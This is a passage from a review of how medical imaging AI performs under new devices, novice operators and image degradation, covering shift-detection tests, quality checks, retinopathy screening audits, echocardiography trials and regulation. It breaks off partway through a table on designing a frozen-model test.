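Munim and colleagues point out that EchoMAE-L's error rises the least only because the model was already inaccurate. A model that gave every patient the same ejection fraction would show no rise, so a robustness test should report the error itself as well as the change. PanEcho, at 3.7%, is a closer competitor to EchoJEPA, at 2.3%, than EchoPrime, at 16.8%, although Munim and colleagues emphasize the contrast with EchoPrime.

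### Matching the damage to a real device

A severity curve can predict accuracy on a new device only if developers know how severe the problem is on that device. They can estimate this from a few dozen unlabelled images by measuring the sharpness of edges, the noise in uniform areas and the range of brightness. They then degrade the old images until their measurements match. Scanning a gel test object with both devices is better, because differences between patients can't affect the comparison.

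The expected accuracy is an average over the severities that occur on the new device:

expected accuracy = Σ accuracy(s) · share of images with severity s

Looking up accuracy only at the average severity is a mistake. Suppose accuracy is 85% with no shadow, 73% when a shadow covers 10% of the image, and 65% when it covers 70%. If one scan in ten has a shadow covering 70% of the image and the rest have none, the expected accuracy is 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 65, or 83%. The average shadow covers 7% of the image, and reading the curve at that point would give about 77%.

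Orzeł-Łomozik and colleagues had no collection of real degraded scans to match, so experts judged which severities looked plausible. A rough calculation can also test plausibility. If their 256-pixel picture covered 15 cm, a 20-pixel blur would be about 1.2 cm long. To blur a frame that much in a thirtieth of a second, the probe would have to move at about 35 cm per second. Even a novice rarely moves the probe that fast while looking for a view of the heart, though images from machines that average several frames would blur at lower speeds.

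Another option is to sort real images by quality. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* did this with photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Mild and moderate loss of clarity had no effect on the AI's detection of diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. Among the least clear images, sensitivity was 81% when the blurred area was around the optic nerve and 88% when it was at the centre of the retina. However, the blur was caused by cloudiness in the patients' eyes, so the clear and blurred images came from different patients. A novice's poor focus might also have a different effect.

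### Photographed chest X-rays

Chest X-rays make it easier to compare simulated with real degradation, because researchers can digitally alter an X-ray and also photograph it. Doctors in clinics without a radiologist already send colleagues phone photos of X-rays, so testing on photographs also has a practical use.

Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020), in *CheXphoto*, photographed 10,507 X-rays on a monitor with a phone on a tripod, changing the room, lighting and screen finish between batches. They also made digitally altered versions of the same X-rays. In one set, they changed contrast and brightness by a factor of about 1.1 or 0.83. In another, they added the striped patterns that cameras pick up from screens, glare, and a tilt that moved each corner inwards by up to 5%. A physician checked that the altered images were still good enough for diagnosis. Phillips and colleagues published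 both kinds of image but didn't compare a model's accuracy on them, so the collection doesn't by itself show that the digital alterations realistically simulate photographs.

Early results on real photographs were encouraging. *CheXpedition* (Rajpurkar, 2020) reported that ten leading models had an average AUC of 0.916 on photographs and 0.924 on the originals. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) then tested eight frozen models on photographs of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Average AUC fell by 0.016, and three of the eight models did significantly worse on the photographs than radiologists did on the original X-rays. The physician taking the pictures had five seconds for each but was told to hold the phone steady and centre the lungs, so these photographs were probably better than many that a busy clinic would produce.

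*Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* (Kuo, Tsai and colleagues, 2021) reported a loss about five times as large. The model's average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.77 on photographs of X-rays from the collection it had trained on, and from 0.75 to 0.67 on photographs of X-rays from another collection. The second collection also supplied the X-rays for the study by Rajpurkar and colleagues, so the type of patient probably doesn't explain the difference, but the models, phones and monitors all differed between the two studies.

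A physician in the Kuo study also photographed the same 202 X-rays with ten combinations of phone and monitor. The intraclass correlation between the model's outputs had a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.77, where 1 would mean the devices made no difference. The choice of phone and monitor therefore changed the output considerably, so no single degradation severity can represent all phone photographs.

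Kuo and colleagues then retrained the model on digitally altered X-rays, using only 175 real photographs to adjust the process. AUC on photographs from the second collection returned to 0.75, the same as on the originals. Adapting the original model with about ten times as many real photographs gave only 0.71. This is good evidence that simulated damage can be realistic enough to be useful, at least when some real photographs guide it. Generic noise may not be enough, since adding simple random noise to training images didn't help Guo and colleagues' networks on other manufacturers' scanners.

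Simulation can also be too harsh. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) added noise to chest X-rays at a level they considered still readable. The accuracy of one model, BiomedCLIP, fell from 76% to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. This loss was far larger than in either study of real photographs, though the models and measures differ too much for a direct comparison. A fairer test would run one model on both versions of the CheXphoto images and check whether it gets the same X-rays wrong in both.

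### Testing whether new images differ

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of images could have come from the same source. The simplest version compares the model's outputs. For each possible score s, it calculates the share of old images and the share of new images that score s or below, F_old(s) and F_new(s), and finds the largest gap between them:

D = max |F_old(s) − F_new(s)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures D, the largest gap between the shares of old and new images that score at or below the same value. Suppose the gap is largest at a score of 0.5, with 80% of old images and 65% of new ones at or below it, so D is 0.15. With 500 images in each set, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.09 only 5% of the time, so a D of 0.15 counts as a shift. With 100 images in each set, the limit is about 0.19, so the same gap doesn't count as a shift.

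Other tests compare the network's internal features, which can be hundreds of numbers per image. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses a formula for how similar two images' features are:

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the two sets come from the same source, the measure should be close to zero. To test whether it is large enough to indicate a shift, researchers pool the images, divide them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the measure, repeating this perhaps 999 times. They report a shift if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original.

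The alternative is to train a classifier to tell old images from new:

1. Divide both the old and the new images into a training part and a test part.
2. Train a network on the training parts to label each image "old" or "new".
3. Run it on the test parts and subtract the average score of the new images from that of the old ones.
4. Use random divisions, as before, to judge whether the difference could be due to chance.

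The separate test images matter because a large network can memorise its training images and seem to distinguish two sets that don't really differ. None of these tests needs diagnoses for the new images, but the classifier needs many more images from the new clinic than the test on outputs does.

### Detection rates on retinal photographs

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) compared these approaches on 130,486 retinal photographs from 31,805 patients at several hospitals. They created shifts by restricting the "new" images to one group, such as women or patients with other eye diseases. For the quality shift, they kept only photographs that graders had rated "adequate", leaving out the "good" and "excellent" ones.

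The table shows the share of repeated trials in which each test detected the shift. Both tests had 1,000 training images from each set, and the columns give the number of test images from each set. The kernel test is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy test that learns its own features.

| Shift and test | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quality, classifier | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
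| Lower quality, kernel | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Other eye diseases, classifier | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Other eye diseases, kernel | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| Only women, classifier | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

All the tests were set to give a false alarm about 5% of the time, so the classifier did no better than chance at detecting the change to women only. But with 30,000 training images, it detected that change in 79% of trials. A shift to photographs too poor to read was much easier to find, and the classifier detected it every time with 100 training images and about 50 test images.

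These numbers are realistic for a hospital but demanding for a small clinic. A clinic that photographs both eyes of 20 patients a day would need 30 working days to collect 1,200 new images for training and testing. A harmful device could therefore be in use for six weeks before the test produced a result.

The kernel test did poorly partly because memory limits forced Koch and colleagues to shrink its images to 96 pixels across instead of 512. Image size wasn't the main reason, because the classifier still did much better on images that small.

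### Identifying the kind of shift

A clinic also needs to know what changed, because correcting a model for a higher rate of disease can make it worse if the real cause is a new camera. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combines tests on the model's outputs and on image features to tell these cases apart. Once either test detects a shift, the method estimates the new rate of disease from the model's outputs and resamples the old images to match it. If the features of the old and new images then match, the rate of disease explains the shift. If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. In that case, the method reports that the rate of disease changed as well if resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

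Combining tests on outputs with tests on features was useful because each detected shifts that the other missed. With 250 new mammography examinations, tests on outputs detected 25% of scanner changes, while tests on features from trained networks detected at least 80%. Tests on outputs were better at detecting changes in the rate of disease. The best features for detecting subtle changes came from networks trained without diagnostic labels, even when the training images were everyday photographs.

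Across chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, the method correctly identified a change in the rate of disease 85% of the time with 500 images. It correctly identified a change of scanner or camera 89% of the time with 500 images or 250 mammogram examinations. When both had changed, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images.

Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish acquisition shift from a change in the patient population, such as more women. A clinic most needs to tell these apart when it introduces novice operators and cheap devices, and recording each patient's age and the device used for each image would help.

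The estimated rate of disease could also be wrong. If a new camera raises every score, more patients may appear to be ill. The method could then report a change in both the camera and the rate of disease, and the clinic might correct for an increase in disease that never happened.

### Harmless alarms and undetected failures

Suppose a model's score is its first feature minus its second. If a new camera adds 5 to both features, any reasonable test on the features will detect this large shift, but the shift is harmless because every image's score stays the same.

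Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, created this situation in two chest X-ray networks by changing features only in directions that the final layer ignores. A test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, and a test on the outputs raised none. When they degraded the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise and changed contrast, tests on features raised alarms in 97% of cases and tests on outputs in 52%. They also shifted the outputs of two other networks directly, and the output test detected the four larger of the six shifts while the feature test detected none.

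The retinal study by Koch and colleagues has more natural examples. Their model had a sensitivity of 66% for retinopathy serious enough to refer. The classifier test detected all three of these shifts every time with 500 test images, but their effects on the model differed:

| New images come only from | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of adequate quality | 66% | 97% |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 82% | 96% |
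| White patients | 54% | 99% |

A shift detector raises the same alarm whether sensitivity has risen, fallen or stayed the same. The effect of a shift can also depend on its direction. When Guo and colleagues trained a prostate MRI network on images from Siemens scanners and tested it on images from other makes, AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.51. When they trained a network on the other makes and tested it on Siemens images, AUC fell by only 0.04. The difference between the two sets of images is the same in both directions, so a test that compares only the images can't predict which network will fail. For the same reason, the separate cluster of phone pictures in the cervical study was weak evidence about accuracy.

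A harmful change can also leave the outputs looking normal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill:

| Device | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| New | 50 | 130 | 180 |

Sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 50%, but the model still flags 18% of patients. If the rest of the score distribution also stays the same, no test that uses only the model's outputs can detect the failure.

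Tests on the features might still detect a change in the images, but some errors produce images that look ordinary. For example, a novice might tilt the probe so that every fetal head measures 8 mm too small, which is roughly a week's growth late in pregnancy. Each scan could then pass for a correct scan of a slightly younger fetus. If head sizes in the clinic have a standard deviation of 50 mm, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.06, which is hard to detect with 500 scans in each set.

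Badea and colleagues also tested whether alarms could predict how much performance would drop. The average change in the output probabilities predicted the loss of accuracy in those probabilities fairly well, but it predicted the loss of AUC less well than guessing the average loss seen in training. Their two main networks had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 the researchers had originally required, so the results are more useful as a demonstration than as a guide to choosing a test. To find out whether a shift is harmful, a clinic still needs diagnoses for at least some of the new images.

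### Rejecting poor images

Shift tests need a batch of images, but software can also check each image as it arrives and prompt the operator to repeat it or withhold the result. The blind-sweep software in Chicago and Nairobi, for example, rejected poor sweeps. Repeating works well when the operator has made a brief mistake. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, fewer than 1% of patients will have three failed attempts in a row. But if the patient has a cloudy lens, every attempt may fail.

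Rejected patients can also be sicker than the rest. In *Synergistic AI-resident approach achieves superior diagnostic accuracy in tertiary ophthalmic care*, a study at a specialist eye clinic, 21% of patients had no usable reference measurement of the optic nerve. Of these, 10.0% had a detached retina, compared with 1.2% of the others, and 7.5% had bleeding inside the eye, compared with 1.5%. But in Glasgow, patients with weak hearts were no more likely than others to lack an AI result.

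A quality check that rejects poor images can raise a model's published accuracy even though the model then finds fewer sick patients. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the worst 20% of images belong to 40 sick and 160 healthy patients. The model has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the good images, but 60% and 75% on the worst ones.

Without a check, the model makes 99 errors in 1,000 patients, or 9.9%. If it rejects the worst 200 images, it makes 43 errors in the remaining 800, or 5.4%, and its sensitivity among patients with a result rises from 78% to 90%. But 40 of the 100 sick patients now have no result. What happens to them depends on the clinic:

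| What the clinic does | Sick patients found | Sick patients not found | Healthy patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every image | 78 | 22 | 77 |
| Rejects the worst 20% and sends those patients home | 54 | 46 | 37 |
| Repeats the scan, succeeds for half, and sends the rest home | 72 | 28 | 41 |
| Refers every rejected patient | 94 | 6 | 197 |

The third row is calculated on the assumption that repeat scans succeed equally often for sick and healthy patients, which is optimistic if the disease spoils the image. Even so, the clinic finds fewer sick patients than it would with no check. Referring every patient whose image is rejected finds the most sick patients, but it sends 120 more healthy people to a specialist than accepting every image does.

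The same effect appears in real data. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports results with and without images that human controllers judged too poor to grade. Excluding these images raised sensitivity from 74% (14 of 19 cases) to 80% (12 of 15), although the AI had correctly flagged two of the four excluded cases. Across all the excluded images, the AI agreed with the human graders in 58 of 62 results, a higher rate than on the remaining images. The reference standard for the excluded images may be unreliable because people also struggled to grade them, but discarding them would have prevented few of the AI's apparent errors.

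That AI had rejected no images, while the human controllers rejected 18.6%. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports a similar gap in India, where human graders considered 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts, and the AI identified only 8% of the ungradable eyes. Software can therefore have a quality check that rejects almost no images.

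General-purpose models that answer questions about images have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues gave several such models, mostly from 2024, images too damaged to diagnose. On average, the models flagged the poor quality in only 19% of MRI scans, 13% of retinal scans and 12% of chest X-rays. The wording of the request made a large difference. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 63% of very noisy MRI scans when it could answer freely, but only 5% when it had to use a fixed format. Developers should test the quality check in the exact form the clinic will use, with images the check should reject.

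## Randomised trials and routine use

An accurate model may do little for patients if it rejects too many of a clinic's images, or if the people it refers never reach a specialist. Researchers can find such problems by observing clinics, but to show that the AI leaves patients better off, they need to compare patients who got it with similar patients who didn't. Few studies have done this. Much of the evidence from routine use concerns screening for diabetic retinopathy.

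### Google's eye screening in Thai clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's retinopathy software. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand was interested because it had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Without the AI, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take ten weeks. The AI could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

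In the clinics, the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to refuse anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses found this frustrating when they thought the photographs showed no disease, and they sometimes wasted time retaking or editing them. The software also had to upload each image, and one nurse said a slow connection had limited her clinic to ten patients in the first two hours of the day.

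An accuracy figure based only on the accepted images would reflect none of this. But the fieldwork had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better or worse off than when they waited weeks for a specialist's opinion.

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured the system's accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. Its sensitivity for vision-threatening retinopathy was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who also read every image. Specificity was about 95% for both.

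This study is weak evidence that Google had solved the earlier problems. It came out two years after the fieldwork, but it ran from December 2018 to March 2020, so screening ended before Beede and colleagues published. It also left out people whose eyes staff couldn't photograph. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, but that figure combines people with signs of disease, people with ungradable images and people with poor eyesight. Because a specialist checked every image as a safety measure, the study doesn't show what would happen if a clinic relied on the AI alone.

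### An audit after 600,000 patients

The same system has since screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of about 400 randomly drawn images each quarter. The analysis covered 4,537 images, each from a different patient, on which three ophthalmologists had reached a consensus.

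The AI classified 20.9% of these images as ungradable, and the ophthalmologists 13.1%, so the AI must have rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could read, or about 9% of the readable ones. Brant and colleagues say they set the quality threshold to favour accuracy in the images that passed. This burdens patients, because one ungradable eye was enough for a referral. The share of patients referred for this reason may differ from 20.9%, because each patient has two eyes, and staff could take three photographs of each and then use drops to widen the pupils.

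For severe retinopathy, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The AI graded four severe cases as moderate, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so all 146 patients with severe disease would have reached an ophthalmologist if they had followed the advice. With 146 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 2.5%. Requiring a consensus probably removed some difficult images, which would make the results look slightly better.

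Random sampling makes this a much better audit than one that follows up only the patients the AI flagged, but it is slow to detect a sudden failure. A quarterly sample of 400 images would contain about 13 eyes with severe disease. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 80%, the auditors would find only about two extra misses in the next quarter.

### Phone-based cameras and non-specialists

Recent studies of phone-based retinal cameras are less informative. Those with experienced operators provide little evidence about novices, and the one with inexperienced operators couldn't measure accuracy for retinopathy. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a phone-based camera with offline AI on hospital outpatients in Liberia. The operators were optometrists with more than five years of experience.

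The AI found 10 of the 11 patients with retinopathy serious enough to refer and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 1,187. These results exclude 159 people, 11.7% of those in the main analysis, who had no readable eye. Sam and colleagues had already excluded 232 people whose eyes they couldn't photograph adequately, mostly because of dense cataracts. In total, about a quarter of the adults got no usable photograph. Among the 80 people in the main analysis who already knew they had diabetes, the group a screening programme would target, 35% had no readable eye.

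*Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Dias, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing novices. After brief training by an ophthalmologist, nursing staff, medical students and doctors with no experience in eye care photographed the eyes of 38 residents of a shelter for older people in São Paulo. A specialist couldn't grade 22 of the 76 eyes because of cloudiness in the eye, yet the AI classed all 76 as normal or abnormal.

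The specialist found no diabetic retinopathy in the readable eyes, so the study couldn't measure the AI's sensitivity for it. The published sensitivity of 25.7% is for any abnormality, including signs of glaucoma and other conditions that the AI wasn't trained to detect. That isn't a fair test of the software, but it shows why a clinic shouldn't take a negative retinopathy result to mean that the eye is healthy.

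Two studies with ordinary cameras provide more evidence on operators who aren't eye doctors. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* used a low-cost benchtop camera and optometrists with 15 days of extra training at a health centre in Punjab. In *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, staff at ten Danish general practices trained with a video and supervised practice shortly before their first patient.

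| Setting and camera | Ungradable, by AI | Ungradable, by people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil Nadu, clinic cameras | 20.9% of images | 13.1% of images | 97.0% (severe disease) | 96.4% |
| Punjab, low-cost benchtop | 0.6% of eyes | 7.3% of eyes | 78.9% (referable disease) | 98.1% |
| Denmark, clinic camera | None | 18.6% of images | 73.7% (any retinopathy) | 90.2% |
| Liberia, phone-based | Not reported | 11.7% of patients | 90.9% (referable disease) | 99.7% |
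| São Paulo, phone-based | None | 28.9% of eyes | Not measurable | Not measurable |

We can't conclude from these rows that software with strict quality checks is more accurate, because they differ in software, patients and definition of disease, and severe retinopathy is easier to see than mild retinopathy.

Rates of ungradable images also vary widely elsewhere. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in use, reports rates from 3% to 24% across several studies. In another study, the AI rated 36% of images ungradable, while an ophthalmologist rated 16% ungradable. The AI classed 41% as needing referral, compared with 24% by manual diagnosis.

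A referral helps only if the patient goes. In Punjab, the researchers could confirm that 9 of 64 referred patients (14%) had sought a review. They couldn't reach 36 of the others, so the true number may be higher. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. In Liberia, 218 of 739 referred patients (29.5%) attended the eye clinic.

Attendance this low can matter more than the model's accuracy. With Punjab's sensitivity of 78.9% and attendance of 14%, about 11% of patients with referable disease would get a specialist's review. Perfect sensitivity would raise that to 14%, while doubling attendance would raise it to 22%.

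### AGILE-Echo and other randomised trials

*Use of artificial intelligence-guided echocardiography to detect cardiac dysfunction*, by Soh, Wright and colleagues, describes the design of AGILE-Echo, a trial in rural and remote Australia that randomises patients to an AI-guided heart scan by a nonexpert or to usual care. Participants have either suspected valve disease or both trouble exercising and risk factors for heart disease. If the AI-guided scan rules out a problem, the patient needs no further scan. If it finds one, treatment can begin. If the result is unclear, the patient gets a conventional scan. Patients in usual care may be referred for a scan by a sonographer, which often involves a delay.

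The main outcome is a diagnosis of heart failure or heart valve disease within 12 months, so the trial tests the whole service, including the benefit of having a scanner nearby. A central laboratory measures and interprets the nonexperts' images, according to the trial's registry entry, Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute's *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Guided Echocardiography to assIst cardiovascuLar Patient managEment (AGILE-Echo)*. A good result would support combining AI guidance with remote experts, but wouldn't show that software can replace them.

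More diagnoses may also not mean healthier patients. Everyone in the AI group gets an early scan, which may find mild disease that would never have caused trouble. It would help to know whether the extra diagnoses led to treatment and fewer hospital admissions.

The registry lists the trial as still enrolling, with a target of 612 participants, and no results for the main outcome appear to be available. Among the first 157 participants, the AI group was slightly older (median age 68 compared with 65) and had a higher predicted ten-year risk of heart failure (20.0% compared with 13.4%). Such imbalances can arise by chance in a small sample. If this one persists, the AI group will probably have more diagnoses even if the scans don't improve detection, so the analysis should adjust for it.

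In the trial's image-quality substudy, fewer than half of patients had adequate images from both windows. Wright and colleagues concluded that AI-guided scans were better suited to occasional use when no sonographer is available than to routinely replacing sonographers.

Two other randomised trials are good evidence about reading scans but don't test scanning by nonexperts. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* assigned stored hospital scans to a first reading by AI or by a sonographer, and cardiologists substantially changed the AI's readings less often than the sonographers'. In the AI ECHO INSIGHT trial, which Buzby (2026) covers in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, AI-drafted reports were non-inferior to human ones. The Taiwanese trauma trial by Chiu and colleagues did randomise novices, but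 they scanned healthy volunteers, so it couldn't measure any effect on care.

### A bedside study that allocated patients in sequence

*The effect of AI-assisted bedside echocardiography on inpatient care* (Frydman, 2026) reports a study in which hospital doctors with no formal training in heart ultrasound scanned 281 inpatients. For the first two months, they used an ordinary bedside device. For the next four, they also had AI that gave feedback during the scan and then analysed the images. The study could easily be mistaken for a randomised trial, but it compared consecutive periods rather than randomly assigned groups.

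The scan changed the patient's care in 32% of cases with AI and 20% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and departments, the odds of a change were 1.87 times as high with AI (95% interval 1.05 to 3.32). Doctors would have to scan about nine patients with AI for one additional change in care (interval 5 to 57). Fewer patients had a formal heart scan by a specialist when doctors used AI (27%, compared with 43% without it).

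The AI period always came second, so the doctors had two months of practice before it began. The patients and the hospital's routines may also have changed. Frydman reports that the result remained in an analysis that allowed for trends over time, but two months without AI is a short baseline for estimating a trend.

The doctors also knew when they were using AI, and they reported the changes in care themselves. Assessors verified these reports, so invented changes are unlikely, but a doctor who trusts the AI may act on a finding when they would otherwise have ordered a formal scan. The changes in care also don't show whether patients benefited. A larger trial could randomise weeks or hospital wards, so that AI and non-AI periods alternate and any improvement with practice affects both about equally.

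### Heart2Miss and the patients nobody rechecks

The Heart2Miss programme brought handheld heart scans to six primary care clinics. Foo, Yeo and colleagues (2026) report in *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* that it screened 1,000 adults with diabetes and no known heart failure, 985 of whom had complete data. The operators were science graduates with four weeks of training, twice the limit in the stricter definition of a novice. They recorded three views of each heart, and software analysed the images.

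More than 90% of scans were usable for measuring the main pumping chamber. After 400 scans, the average scan time had fallen from 11.0 to 8.3 minutes, and the share of scans with all three views had risen from 88.0% to 92.2%.

The programme identified 10 people with symptomatic heart failure and 109 with heart changes that can precede it. The first scan ruled out an abnormality in 77.3% of people, and only 1.0% needed referral to a major hospital. That would greatly reduce specialists' workload if the negative results were correct. But Foo and colleagues mention a confirmatory scan only for people the first scan hadn't cleared, so the results don't show how many of the roughly 761 people it cleared had disease.

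Partial verification occurs when only some patients get the reference test and the AI's result influences which ones do. It can arise even in a well-designed trial. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* describes a randomised trial of software that reads the heart's electrical trace. Only a positive result triggered an email suggesting a heart ultrasound. Such a trial can still compare how many diagnoses each group receives, but the routine scans alone aren't enough to calculate the software's sensitivity.

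Suppose 1,000 people have an AI scan and 100 of them are ill:

| AI result | Ill | Healthy | Reference test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | Everyone |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 | Nobody |

The clinic's records will contain 80 correct alarms, 90 false ones and no missed cases, so the AI will seem to have a sensitivity of 100%, although the true figure is 80%. The records do give the correct positive predictive value, 80 out of 170, because everyone flagged had the test.

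The clinic can estimate sensitivity if it also tests a random sample of the people the AI cleared:

sensitivity = f · p / [f · p + (1 − f) · m]

Here f is the share of people flagged, p is the share of flagged people who are ill, and m is the share of cleared people who are ill. If the clinic tests 83 of the 830 cleared people and finds 2 ill, m is 2.4% and the formula gives a sensitivity of about 80%. Adding only those 2 missed cases to the 80 detected ones would overstate sensitivity at 98%, because each person tested represents ten cleared people.

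The sample has to be random, because m will probably be too high if doctors recheck only the cleared patients who worry them. The sample also has to be large, since 2 cases out of 83 are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from about 53% to 97%.

Heart2Miss's sensitivity is similarly uncertain because it is unknown how many of the people cleared by the first scan were ill. The following estimates assume that all 119 diagnosed people were among those the scan hadn't cleared. Sensitivity would be about 94% if 1% of the cleared people were ill, and 76% if 5% were. Testing 100 of the cleared people at random and finding no disease would put the share who were ill below about 4%.

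### What a clinic can monitor without diagnoses

Rechecking patients is expensive, but a clinic can track several warning signs from its ordinary records. It should break them down by operator and device, because an average over the whole clinic can hide one person's difficulty with one camera. This invented example has 200 similar patients in each row:

| Operator and camera | Result on first attempt | Result in the end | Referred for disease |
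|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse A, old camera | 90% | 96% | 12% |
| Nurse A, new camera | 78% | 95% | 12% |
| Nurse B, old camera | 70% | 95% | 12% |
| Nurse B, new camera | 58% | 93% | 5% |

The final output rates are almost the same, so a clinic that recorded only those would see little wrong. On first attempts, both nurses' output rates are 12 percentage points lower with the new camera, and nurse B needs many more repeat scans than nurse A with either camera. More practice might help nurse B, while better lighting or different settings might help everyone who uses the new camera.

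The referral rate in the last row is more worrying. With 200 patients per row, a drop from 12% to 5% would rarely happen by chance. The model may be accepting nurse B's poor images from the new camera and missing disease in them. A specialist could review those images first instead of a random sample from the whole clinic.

A high referral rate can be just as good a reason to suspect a program, even without any confirmed diagnoses. Before choosing software for the Punjab clinic, the researchers compared three commercial programs on the same patients. One found retinopathy in 89% of eyes, while the human graders found it in 27%.

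Recording referrals for disease separately from those for ungradable images is useful because the two can move in opposite directions. A change can also appear in the distribution of the model's scores before it appears in the referral rate. If healthy patients' typical score rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, referrals may barely change at first. The statistical shift tests can check whether such a change is larger than chance would explain.

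Clinics comparing rejection rates between nurses also need to allow for differences between the nurses' patients. In Tamil Nadu, the AI rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. At those rates, a nurse would have about 18% of images rejected if a fifth of her patients were over 60. An equally skilled nurse would have about 25% rejected if three fifths were. Comparing rejection rates within patient age groups removes most of this effect.

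None of these signs can show that the model is accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave every rate unchanged. They are most useful for deciding where to investigate, alongside a random audit like the one in Tamil Nadu.

### What regulators ask

In 2020, MIT Technology Review reported that US and European rules focused mainly on accuracy and didn't explicitly require AI to improve patients' outcomes. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation for retinal diagnostic software (Title 21, section 886.1100) does cover devices and operators. Manufacturers must describe how camera hardware affects performance and set minimum specifications. They must also provide training in taking good images and test how it affects users' performance.

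A related US regulation covers software that guides image acquisition, such as Caption Guidance. The software's labelling must describe the intended users, their recommended training and any compatible equipment. Use by a health worker with less training, or with a probe the labelling does not list, may therefore fall outside the conditions for which the FDA cleared the product.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also requires manufacturers to specify the intended users and provide the information needed to choose compatible equipment. Developers of software for mobile platforms must account for the platform's features and for conditions such as varying light.

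European rules on monitoring after launch are broader than those in the US. They require manufacturers to keep collecting and analysing data on a device's performance throughout its life. In the US, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can order further surveillance of particular devices. Neither system generally requires companies to publish their software's accuracy broken down by operator or camera. Brant and colleagues, who believe they carried out the first large audit of an approved eye-screening AI after launch, recommend that companies publish performance data.

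Buyers should also check which part of a product has approval. Sam and colleagues list European certification for the AI software used in Liberia, but US clearance only for the camera. Approval doesn't guarantee good performance on local equipment. The Punjab researchers originally included an FDA-approved program in their comparison, but it was dropped after an interim analysis because its specificity on images from the low-cost camera was too low.

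## Designing a test that separates the causes of error

A hospital that gives midwives a cheap probe changes both the operator and the device, so accuracy in the new clinic can't show which change caused the errors. A hospital, regulator or developer can find out by testing the same frozen model with each combination of operator and device.

Suppose a health service wants to use a model that estimates gestational age from blind ultrasound sweeps of the abdomen and flags any fetus that isn't lying head down. Its developers trained it on sweeps that sonographers made with hospital machines. The service plans to give it to midwives who have never used ultrasound, along with a handheld probe and eight hours of training. All the results for this service are invented.

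### The four tests

The service first runs a few handheld images through the software to check that the software keeps their proportions, because a resizing error would look like a fault in the probe. It then measures the model's average error in dating pregnancies, using an early scan as the reference standard. The operators don't see the early scan's date or the model's estimate.

| Test | Operator and device | Average error | What it isolates |
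|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sonographer, hospital machine | 4.0 days | Compared with the developers' own results: the effect of local women and local conditions |
| 2 | Sonographer, handheld | 4.5 days | Compared with test 1: the effect of the probe in expert hands |
| 3 | Midwife, hospital machine | 4.4 days | Compared with test 1: the effect of the midwife on a familiar machine |
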